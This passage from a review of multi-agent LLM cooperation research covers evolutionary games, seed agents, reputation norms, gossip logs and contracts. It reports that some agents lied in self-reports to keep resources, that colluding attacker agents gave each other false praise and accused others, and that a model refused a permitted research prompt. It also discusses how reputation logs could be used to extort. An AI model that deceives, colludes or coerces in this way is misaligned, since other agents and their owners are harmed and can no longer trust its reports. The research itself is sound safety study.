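Later experiments support much of this. Grok's cooperation rate more than tripled when the units changed, and two careful studies reached opposite conclusions about Llama. De Melo and colleagues disguised their game as a choice between a green and a blue project, but all three recent models still mentioned tit for tat in their explanations. The worry about incompetence is somewhat weaker now, because the recent models passed the harmony game and treated generous and extortionate partners very differently. It still applies to cooperation in the last round.

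The best reply is that these games can measure the properties the essay recommends studying. Besides counting cooperative moves, Pal and colleagues measured whether a model retaliates, whether it forgives, and whether a partner could profit by exploiting it. Some of these properties appear only in relation to other agents. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version of the essay's argument, explicitly includes properties of this kind, and a repeated game is one of the simplest ways to observe them.

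A model's failures in these tests are more informative than its successes. Cooperation in a ten-round game is weak evidence that an agent will cooperate in a supply contract. But if converting the payoffs from pounds to pence changes an agent's behaviour, there is good reason to check for the same fault before letting it negotiate prices. Similar agents have already tended to act alike both in a game and in software work.

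Direct evidence that results carry over would be an even stronger answer. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites a paper on this question by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. Even if such predictions hold for scientific teamwork, where the agents share a goal, they would need separate testing in bargaining, where the agents' owners want different things. A company could begin by running the games with the prompt, payoffs and model version it plans to deploy. This would address much of the objection about framing, though the agent might still recognise the test.

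## Cooperative and aggressive agents in mixed populations

Reciprocators do worse than defectors if they meet other reciprocators too rarely, so a lone newcomer playing tit for tat cannot spread among defectors. Axelrod's answer was that newcomers can arrive as a group and so meet each other more often.

### How small a cluster can succeed

In the earlier example of ten-round matches (δ = 0.9), tit for tat earned 30 points against itself and 9 against a permanent defector, and defectors earned 10 from each other. If reciprocators are so rare that defectors almost never meet one, a defector averages 10 points per match. A reciprocator that meets other reciprocators in a share p of its matches averages 30p + 9(1−p), so it outscores the defecting majority when p is greater than 1/21.

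The earlier threshold for random meetings, 1/17, was similar, but it was a share of the whole population. A cluster can be a dozen agents among a million, provided its members meet each other often enough. Longer relationships lower the threshold, which with these payoffs is (1−δ)/(3−δ), or 1/7 at δ = 2/3 and 1/201 at δ = 0.99.

By contrast, no amount of clustering helps defectors invade a population of tit-for-tat players. Defectors earn 14 from each tit-for-tat player and 10 from each other, while tit-for-tat players earn 30 from each other.

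In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played their neighbours on various networks, and their strategies evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure.

### What models write when told to be aggressive

Permanent defectors are easy to displace because they earn little from each other, but language models write less crude strategies. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for complete strategies instead of single moves. For each model and each of three prompts, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which ChatGPT-4o turned into programs. The default prompt described the game openly, the second had the model criticise and rewrite its first draft, and the third disguised the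 game as a scenario such as a trade negotiation. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for dealing with a fellow scientist, so they changed that disguise to one about commercial engineers, which did not cause the same problem.

The cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically. They usually cooperated first and then played roughly tit for tat. The aggressive strategies typically defected first but still reacted to their partners. Under the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26 to 30 per cent of rounds, and some of Claude's tried cooperating after several rounds of mutual defection. The programs exchanged only moves, so none could make a threat. The experiment compares trusting first with defecting first, which is only a small part of what coercion can involve.

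These are the average points per round for ChatGPT-4o's programs under the default prompt, in matches of 1,000 rounds:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| **Cooperative** | 1.55 | 3.00 |

The aggressive programs won head to head, but scored much less with cooperative partners than those partners scored with each other. The aggressive programs also scored 1.81 with each other, where constant defectors would score 1, and this makes an aggressive majority harder to displace. The cluster calculation shows that the cooperative programs would need 18 per cent of their meetings to be with each other, while tit for tat would need about 0.05 per cent against constant defectors in matches this long.

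### Which type takes over

Willis and colleagues then put the three types into populations of twelve. In each generation, every player played every other, using a randomly drawn program of its type for each match. One player, chosen with probability proportional to its score, was then copied, and the copy replaced a random member of the population. This continued until only one type remained. A type with no advantage would take over with a probability equal to its initial share, which is 33 per cent if it starts with four players and 67 per cent if it starts with eight.

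In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows how often the aggressive type took over in each study, as a range across the three prompts. "Errors" means that each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

| | 4 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, errors | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12, errors |
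|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No advantage** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| **ChatGPT-4o** | 13–19% | 16–28% | 35–66% | 59–63% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 4–16% | 15–37% | 36–50% | 41–61% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |

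Without errors, the aggressive type never did better than chance. Under the default prompt and from an equal start, ChatGPT-4o's populations ended up cooperative in 53 per cent of runs, neutral in 33 per cent and aggressive in 14 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 49, 47 and 4 per cent. Selection worked against aggression, much as it works against extortion, because a type that spreads depends increasingly on what it earns against its own kind.

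ChatGPT-4o's 66 per cent, from a start of eight aggressive players, is almost exactly chance, because cooperative and aggressive players in that population both average 1.94 points a round. A cooperative player meets reciprocators in only three of its eleven matches. With fewer reciprocators at the start, aggressive players would have had the advantage.

The ranges suggest that the prompt matters at least as much as the company behind the model, which Zúñiga Bolívar concludes is the best predictor of the outcome. With eight aggressive players and no errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive type took over in 12 per cent of runs under the default prompt and in 59 per cent after self-criticism.

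That increase is less alarming than it looks, because much of it came from programs that were labelled aggressive but largely cooperated. Under the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs scored 1.00 against each other, the score for permanent mutual defection. After self-criticism they scored 2.43, and cooperative programs scored 2.77 against them. Willis and colleagues, who found the same pattern in ChatGPT-4o, warn that self-criticism makes aggression more viable, but they also attribute the higher scores to more cooperation by the aggressive programs.

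### Why errors help aggression

Errors raised the aggressive type's chances in 35 of the 36 comparisons behind the table. Willis and colleagues suggest that when any defection might be an accident, there is less reason to retaliate, so mild aggression goes unpunished.

Most of the figures have a simpler explanation. Errors reduce what reciprocators earn from each other, which shrinks their selective advantage. Under the default prompt, errors cut the score for pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative programs from 2.99 points a round to 2.07, below the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players average in the long run when moves go wrong. As the types' scores converge, chance plays a larger part in which type takes over, and most results with errors are near the 33 or 67 per cent expected from chance alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception, because its aggressive type took over in 77 per cent of 500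 runs under the disguised prompt, too far above 67 per cent to be luck.

### Larger groups

In a two-player match, a reciprocator can direct its retaliation at the player who defected, but in a larger group it often can't. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three group games under "collective" or "selfish" instructions. Players saw only how many group members had cooperated in the last round. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher scores.

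In one of the games, each contribution doubles in value and the group shares it equally. A contributor gets back half of what it put in when in a group of four, but only 1/32 in a group of 64. The table shows the final share of users with collective instructions and, after the slash, the group's total payoff on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 100 (best possible).

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
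|---|---|---|
| **Contributing to a shared fund** | 40% / 65 | 11% / 4 |
| **Preventing a disaster if half contribute** | 18% / 57 | 9% / 23 |
| **Harvesting a shared resource** | 56% / 91 | 19% / 15 |

Small groups probably did better because chance sometimes puts four collective agents together, and such a group can earn enough to attract imitators. This is Axelrod's cluster formed by chance, and a group of 64 will hardly ever consist of all collective agents that way. Large anonymous groups therefore need some other support for cooperation, such as reputations or enforceable rules.

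### Seed agents

A few cooperative agents might change how the others in a population behave, whereas selection changes a population by replacing its members. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to influence other agents in this way and called it a seed agent.

The training used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Team members speak in turn and then vote, and the majority decides the team's move. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. There are ten rounds, and points are multiplied by three in the fifth, five in the eighth and ten in the tenth. A larger model, Kimi-K2, wrote about 300,000 training examples in which a team member argues for cooperation and votes for it. Hsing and colleagues filtered out examples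 containing reasoning about retaliation, and favoured those in which the team kept cooperating after the other side had exploited it.

In scenarios not used in training, teams of five unmodified Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one of the five with a seed raised this to 62.2 per cent, and a team of five seeds reached 95.6 per cent. Five agents trained on general reasoning problems cooperated in only 31 per cent, so the higher rates were due to the content of the training.

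Results varied widely around the average. In a smaller test with five games per scenario, one seed raised cooperation from 38 to 80 per cent in a dispute over computer memory, but only from 32 to 36 per cent in a trade war. But in teams of ten or fifteen, cooperation reached at least 98 per cent in both scenarios with a single seed, probably because every speech reached more teammates.

Seeds raised cooperation mainly by persuasion. When Hsing and colleagues let the seed announce its vote but give no reasons, cooperation dropped from 62 to 38 per cent. The seed's example can therefore explain at most 13 of the 37 points that a seed added, and its own vote accounts for some of those. Punishment played no visible role because the training had selected against it.

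Part of the effect lasted after an unmodified agent replaced the seed. Teams that had reached 92.6 per cent cooperation with one seed still cooperated in 64.3 per cent of rounds without it. But a seed trained to argue for defecting cut cooperation among Llama agents from 62 to 13 per cent, so a group that one agent can persuade to cooperate may be just as easy to persuade to defect.

The teammates were also receptive to appeals for cooperation. In the trade and computer-memory scenarios, their instructions made the combined total of both sides the primary objective, so a seed only had to point out that cooperation would raise that total. Agents whose owners have different goals would have less reason to listen.

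### What cooperation cost the seeds

Hsing and colleagues do not report the score of the seeds' team separately, but they state that their main experiments used an opponent that always defects. Against such an opponent, a team loses 6 points in a round when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, before the multipliers. If the team's cooperation was spread evenly over the rounds, raising its cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent would have lowered its total from about −94 to −122, where −150 is the worst possible. The two teams' combined score would have risen, but only because the defector gained more than the cooperators lost. This is a rough estimate of the risk, because some of the study's cooperation rates and combined scores are hard to reconcile with an opponent that always defects.

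The risk follows from the training. A seed keeps voting for cooperation whatever the other team does, so it is not a trust-first agent. Tit for tat would have scored 3 points less than constant defection in the first round and the same in every round after that.

The trained model did better in Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents must trade sugar and spice to survive and can break a deal after making it. Without further training, it completed 91.5 per cent of its trades, compared with 21.6 per cent for the unmodified model. Of the trained agents that died, 85 per cent died of old age instead of starvation, compared with 13 per cent of the unmodified agents. The trained agents also had three times as much wealth at death. Both populations had instructions to maximise their own advantage.

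However, this comparison is between a population made up entirely of trained agents and one with none, so it doesn't show a few seeds changing a crowd. Hsing and colleagues tested that separately, by mixing trained agents that had altruistic instructions with unmodified agents that had neutral ones:

| Share of trained agents | Successful trades between neutral agents | The same, late in the run |
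|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| **20%** | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| **40%** | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| **50%** | 38.2% | 55.3% |

The neutral agents improved clearly only when half the population was trained, and then only late in the run. Trades were private, so a trained agent could influence just one partner at a time, and neutral agents whose early offers failed tended to become more self-interested. The trained agents completed at least 97 per cent of their trades with each other, and they were cooperating this way long before they changed the neutral agents' behaviour. Their instructions told them to accept bad deals to save a starving partner, but the study reports only the neutral agents' results for these populations, so how much the trained agents gave up is unknown.

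### Rivalry between groups

Competition with outsiders might also make a group more cooperative. According to one theory, repeated play and rivalry between groups reliably sustain human cooperation only together. Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this with three small open models in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*. Six copies of a model formed two teams of three and played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and neutral names for the moves. Either player could end a match early.

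In the first condition everyone played everyone, and each agent's goal was the highest personal score. In the second, agents played only members of the other team and aimed for the highest group score. The third had matches within and between teams, and both goals. The models cooperated in these shares of rounds:

| | Repeated play | Group rivalry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 14B** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
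| **Phi-4 reasoning** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito 14B** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen and Phi-4 fit the theory, but Cogito does not. Cogito also answered questions about the game less accurately, so it may cooperate more out of habit than strategy.

The increase for Qwen and Phi-4 came mostly from matches between teammates, which the rivalry-only condition did not include. Both models also cooperated more often on the first move, before they knew which team their partner belonged to. Phi-4 did so in 43 per cent of matches in the combined condition, compared with 29 per cent in each of the others. Tonini and Galke treat this as evidence for the theory. But in the combined condition two of a player's five possible partners were teammates, whose points counted towards its goal, so part of the reason to open with cooperation was the chance that the partner was a teammate.

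The goals may explain some of the rest, because an agent told to get the highest personal score may try to beat its partners. In tests by Pal and colleagues, the aim of beating partners led most models to defect constantly. An experiment would have to give the agents the same goal in all three conditions to separate the effect of rivalry from that of the instructions. It would also need to compare earnings, which Tonini and Galke did not do because agents that ended matches early had played different numbers of rounds.

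## Cooperation when partners change

Direct reciprocity works only if the same partners meet again. Suppose the members of a group of ten pair up at random in every round, and each never again cooperates with anyone who has defected on it. An agent that defects gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points every time it meets that partner again (1 instead of 3). Cooperating therefore scores at least as well as defecting only if the two can expect to meet at least once more. At δ = 0.9 an agent can expect nine further rounds, so with nine possible partners it can expect to meet the same one once more. In a group of a hundred, the expected number of further meetings falls to one eleventh, and defecting scores higher.

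Agents that buy services from strangers are in much the same position as the larger group. To cooperate, they need either information about how a stranger has treated others or rules that change what an agent gains by defecting.

### Four aids to cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such aids using the same models and games. The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was entered twice, with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, which are games where everyone gains if all cooperate but selfish reasoning leads players away from cooperating.

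- In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- In the *public goods game*, three players each keep a point or put it into a fund, which grows by half and pays out equally to all three. A contributor gets back only half of what it put in.
- In the *traveller's dilemma*, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that number. Otherwise the player with the lower number earns it plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Naming one less than the partner always pays, so both end up at 2.
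- In the *trust game*, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns. Trust and sharing earn 10 each. A partner that keeps everything gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing, and if the investor also holds back, both get 4.

The earlier experiments used repetition to aid cooperation. The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and they see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players change partners every round and see the new partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's past opponents, and of those opponents' own opponents.

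Players can delegate their moves to a mediator, a program whose rule everyone knows in advance. One such mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating to it is never worse than defecting. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, just as the player would have. If the partner does, both earn 2 instead of 1.

A contract transfers points between players based on their moves, and takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose a defector must give the other player 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator now earns 1, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, while cooperating with a defector earns 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Cooperation is therefore the better move whatever the partner does. The models designed the mediators and contracts and voted on which proposal to use.

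Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four aids can work in principle in any game with a Nash equilibrium that leaves everyone worse off than some other outcome, as mutual defection does. Each aid can make the better outcome a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by deviating at any point. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough δ, and reputation requires the fuller record that goes back to the start.

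The proof punishes deviation with a return to the original game's equilibrium, as Friedman's proof of the folk theorem does. A mediator defects on behalf of the players who delegate to it unless everyone delegates. With a contract, the players defect if anyone refuses to sign. If everyone signs, the payments make cooperation the best move. When agents see only a partner's own record, Tewolde and colleagues can prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on punishments that nobody would want to carry out.

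As with the folk theorem, bad outcomes can last too: universal defection remains an equilibrium under every one of the aids.

### How the models scored

Tewolde and colleagues compared the games by putting all payoffs on one scale, where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. Each possible combination of models played each game three times under every aid except reputation, which already mixes the players. The study included more than 50,000 decisions. The last column gives the published averages, and the other columns give the payoffs in each game, converted to the same scale.

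| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No aid** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| **Reputation, partner's record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
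| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

In single rounds with no aid, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but a fifth of the time in public goods games, and its average score of −0.13 was lower than if every player had defected.

The models did much worse overall when partners changed. In every game, either form of reputation led to worse results than repetition with the same partner, although the chance of another round was the same. In the traveller's dilemma, reputation helped very little.

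Repetition nearly matched contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and beat them in the trust game, but achieved only about a third of the possible gain in the other two games. In those games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, even though they knew they would probably meet the same players again. Axelrod's successful programs almost never did this. In the public goods game, an early defection is especially hard to repair because retaliation also hurts the third player.

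Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Claude was the one conspicuous loser under contracts. It averaged 0.85 points in public goods, less than the 1 point it would have scored if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each agent would have scored under full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Its results varied so much between runs that one bad contract may explain most of the loss, but the case shows that agents can sign agreements that leave them worse off than no agreement.

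### What went wrong with reputation

When partners changed, the models other than the two Gemini entrants defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds in public goods and the traveller's dilemma. Later in the game, they defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners that had defected in the previous round. Surprisingly, they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

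A reciprocator should do the opposite, and Tewolde and colleagues found no appeals to reciprocity in the models' reasoning under reputation. But the comparison isn't entirely fair. Agents played in every round, so partners lacked a history only in round one, before anyone had met a defector. In later rounds, an agent had often lost points to other partners, and a partner that had cooperated in the last round might have defected in the two before it. The models may have been reacting more to the state of the whole population than to their current partner.

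In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round (δ). When models could see only the partner's record, the score fell from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.32 at 0.9. In theory, a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable, so the score should have risen. Some of this may be chance, because another set of scores varied in a way that no sensible strategy would produce. With the fuller record, Gemini without reasoning scored 0.89 when it could see two rounds back, 0.09 when it could see three and 0.80 when it could see four.

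Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that some aids are easier to understand than others. A contract states the new payoffs, while a record has to be interpreted, and under reputation the models expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions far more often than under any other aid. The fuller record, which theory favours, may only have added clutter. Tewolde also stresses that the study tested only one or two versions of each aid. Its reputation systems, for example, gave the agents no way to agree on what counts as bad behaviour.

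### When successful models spread

Tewolde and colleagues then ran replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, starting from equal shares of the six models. They left out reputation because its scores come from mixed groups and cannot be broken down by pairing.

| | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No aid** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediator** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
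| **Contract** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without an aid, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that others could exploit, and everyone's earnings fell. With an aid, the models that cooperated well with each other earned the most and took over the population. Qwen3-30B did well at first in the public goods game with contracts but ended second from last, probably because it depended on partners that became rare, as the strategy Harrington did in Axelrod's simulation.

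The result for repetition is the most encouraging, because repetition doesn't need a mediator or anyone to enforce a contract. But the 0.992 figure comes from the survivors playing each other, and in some games few kinds of agent survived. In the traveller's dilemma, the final population earned the maximum of 5, and Gemini with reasoning was the only model that earned it in every run. The simulation also never introduced a new model, so it doesn't show whether an agent built to exploit the survivors could have spread among them.

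### Why a refusal is hard to judge

Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to how it has treated others. Theorists usually study it with a donation game, in which a donor can give up c points to give another player a larger benefit of b points. CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma is equivalent to both players deciding at once whether to donate, with c = 1 and b = 2, plus one point for each player whatever they choose.

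In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund proposed a simple system called image scoring. Helping raises a donor's score, refusing lowers it, and donors help only recipients with a good score. This keeps out players who never help if qb > c, where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score, b is the recipient's gain from being helped, and c is the donor's loss from helping.

Suppose A punishes D, a known defector, by refusing to help. Observers who see only the refusal lower A's score, so A may lose help in later rounds. Anyone who then refuses to help A loses score as well. A is therefore better off helping everybody, but once enough agents do that, defectors can exploit them again. Agents that help everybody are called second-order free riders because they leave others to punish defectors and lose score for it.

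The remedy is to judge a refusal by its target. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms that can keep cooperation stable when every reputation is either good or bad, and under all eight, a good agent that refuses a bad one stays good. But an observer must then also know the recipient's reputation, which depends on how the recipient treated others and on those others' reputations. This is why the proof for reputation in CoopEval needs the fuller record.

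Simulations in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) show how much the norm matters. Under all four norms below, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad, but the norms differ on how to treat bad recipients. The last column gives the level of cooperation, from 0 to 1, when the benefit of helping is five times the cost and everyone agrees on everyone's reputation.

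| | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern judging** | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| **Image scoring** | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| **Shunning** | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

The ranking of the norms changes if observers keep separate opinions. Under stern judging, cooperation drops to nearly zero. If two observers disagree about D and A refuses to help D, the one who thinks well of D sees an offence, while the other sees a justified refusal. They then disagree about A too, and the disagreement spreads. Cooperation falls much less under image scoring, which ignores D's reputation when judging A.

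Pires and colleagues also asked 21 language models to judge donors in 43,200 short scenarios. Nearly all the models gave the same judgements when the recipient was good. When the recipient was bad, most rated helping as good but differed in how they judged refusals, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging. Its norm produced the most cooperation when reputations were shared and the least when they were private. Telling a model that its goal was to maximise cooperation moved it towards image scoring, which is a safe choice when reputations are private but a mediocre one when they are shared.

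The scenarios were about people, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. Still, the disagreement suggests a risk in mixed populations of agents, where two agents running different models could see the same refusal, with the same facts about the recipient, and judge it in opposite ways.

### The donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) describes an early experiment that let language models work out their own norms. Twelve agents running the same model started with 10 units each and played twelve rounds. In each round, a donor could give any amount, and the recipient received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so direct reciprocity was impossible. The donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given in the previous round, what share that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up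 to three steps.

After the twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions, and a new generation began. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents generally became more generous over the generations, GPT-4o's became less generous in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's showed no clear trend. Vallinder and Hughes plotted average final wealth on scales that went up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Giving everything every time would have produced 30,720 units.

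Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of the five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its resources in those runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two where cooperation failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society slides into defection if its early generosity falls below some threshold. That would fit the theory that reciprocators need enough of their own kind, though five runs are too few to locate a threshold.

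The experiment came closest to coercion in a version with punishment, where a donor could spend some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini's agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer than they did without this option. Claude's agents ended up richer, but they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Either the possibility of punishment kept them generous, or the improvement was partly luck.

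Information about third parties seemed to help agents cooperate. When donors saw only the recipient's last move, cooperation grew less among Claude's agents and not at all among Gemini's. CoopEval found the reverse, perhaps because its fuller record branches at every step, while a donor in this experiment saw at most three numbers.

However, the one late Claude strategy that Vallinder and Hughes print in detail sets the donation mostly by what the recipient gave, with a smaller weight on what the recipient's partner had given. It does not use this information to excuse justified refusals. A recipient that had been moderately stingy towards a miser would get less than one that had been equally stingy towards a generous agent. If other agents played this way, they were using information about third parties to estimate how generous the population was, not to decide who deserved punishment.

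All three models date from 2024, and all the agents in each society used the same model. The study therefore provides only early evidence that agents with identical instructions can develop very different norms.

### Gossip

In the donor game, every agent automatically received accurate records. Agents with different owners may instead have to rely on what others tell them. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) reports that a system combining direct encounters with gossip kept cooperation from collapsing. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed test, using a system called ALIGN.

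The main experiment is a donation game with c = 1 and b = 5. Nine agents running the same model play 36 rounds, no pair meets twice, and a donor in one round is a recipient in the next. Only the two players see what the donor does. The recipient then posts a message about it to a permanent public log, choosing one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or criticism. Every agent has instructions to pursue only its own long-term reward.

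A donor that refuses to help saves c now but, if others learn of it, loses b in the next round, when it needs help itself. Helping is therefore worthwhile if δb ≥ c, which here means that δ must be at least 0.2, and the main runs set it at 0.99. Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can support cooperation under the same condition as full public records, for instance if recipients report truthfully and donors refuse anyone reported for defecting. Universal defection is also an equilibrium if everyone ignores the log.

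The table shows how often donors helped. In the column for a known last round, agents knew the game would end after round 36, while in the other columns their instructions described it as endless. In the last column, donors could also post reports about themselves.

| | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip and self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
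| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% | 2% | 94% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0% | 73% | 0% | 22% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 36% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat** | 0% | 94% | 0% | 73% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% | 54% | 15% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% | 0% | 71% |

Gossip raised cooperation for all eight models, in most cases from zero. DeepSeek with reasoning also helped more when it stood to gain from helping. It never helped at δ = 0.1, helped 80 per cent of the time at 0.5, and always helped at 0.99. When it knew which round was last, it did not help at all, which suggests that it applied backward induction, although its prompt explained how. GPT-4o Mini almost always helped under all of these conditions, so its cooperation is weak evidence about the effect of gossip.

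The benefit carried over to a simulated market in which sellers can save money by supplying poor goods. Once buyers could post reviews, DeepSeek's sellers raised their share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent. GPT-4o Mini's sellers reached only 13 per cent, and total earnings in its market did not improve.

### False reports

ALIGN does not check whether messages are true. In one game, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite received nothing, yet praised the donor for cooperating. In another, a Qwen agent received a gift, reported a defection and urged others to withhold help from the donor. Most of the groups cooperated despite mistakes like these, partly because agents could compare the log with their own experience.

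Zhu and colleagues also added deliberate attackers. When one agent always defected and posted nothing, the others gradually stopped helping it. A harder test used two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, but not all, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers.

Letting donors report on themselves did more harm. The recipient could still contradict a lie, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the system continues to promote cooperation across most models, which is true of five of the eight. DeepSeek with reasoning always helped and told the truth. But cooperation collapsed to between 0 and 22 per cent with Qwen, Kimi and Llama, whose donors reported their own actions truthfully in less than half of the rounds. A Qwen agent reasoned that nobody had a track record in the first round, so it could keep its unit,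 claim to have given it, and leave later agents unsure whom to believe. Enough agents did this that cooperation never began in any of Qwen's groups.

Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 also reduced cooperation sharply, unless the agents had agreed beforehand what the numbers meant. Even then, several models did worse than with open messages. When an agent criticises a refusal in a message, other agents learn both what happened and how to judge it. Tewolde thinks the reputation systems in CoopEval lacked this.

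That difference may help explain why ALIGN's groups cooperated so much more than CoopEval's did under reputation, but the studies also differed in other ways. In ALIGN, a gift was worth five times what the giver gave up, compared with twice in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. Every agent in an ALIGN group also ran the same model, which made them more likely to judge alike. Testing ALIGN's public log in CoopEval's mixed population would show how much the gossip itself contributes.

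A public log also lets each recipient pressure the agents it reports on. If bad reports reduce future income, a recipient can demand better terms in return for a good report, and the threat of a bad one works even if that report would be false. Zhu and colleagues warn that people could misuse such systems to ostracise others unfairly, but their experiments did not include an agent that bargained over its reports.

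## Signing first: contracts between AI agents

Contracts worked best among the aids to cooperation that Tewolde and colleagues compared. A contract took effect only if everyone signed, which matters to an agent deciding whether to sign first because it would not be bound unless all the others signed too.

### When the signature binds

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players can sign a contract that commits its signatories to cooperate. Without a contract, both defect and earn 1 point each. One player signs first, and its partner then decides whether to sign too. The table gives the first signer's points before its partner's.

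| | Partner signs | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract binds once both have signed** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **First signature binds at once** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |

In the first version, signing first risks nothing. A selfish partner would rather get 3 than 1, so it signs. If it refuses anyway, the signer defects and is no worse off than before. In the second version, the signer has to cooperate whatever its partner does. A selfish partner would rather get 5 than 3, so it refuses and defects, and the signer gets 0.

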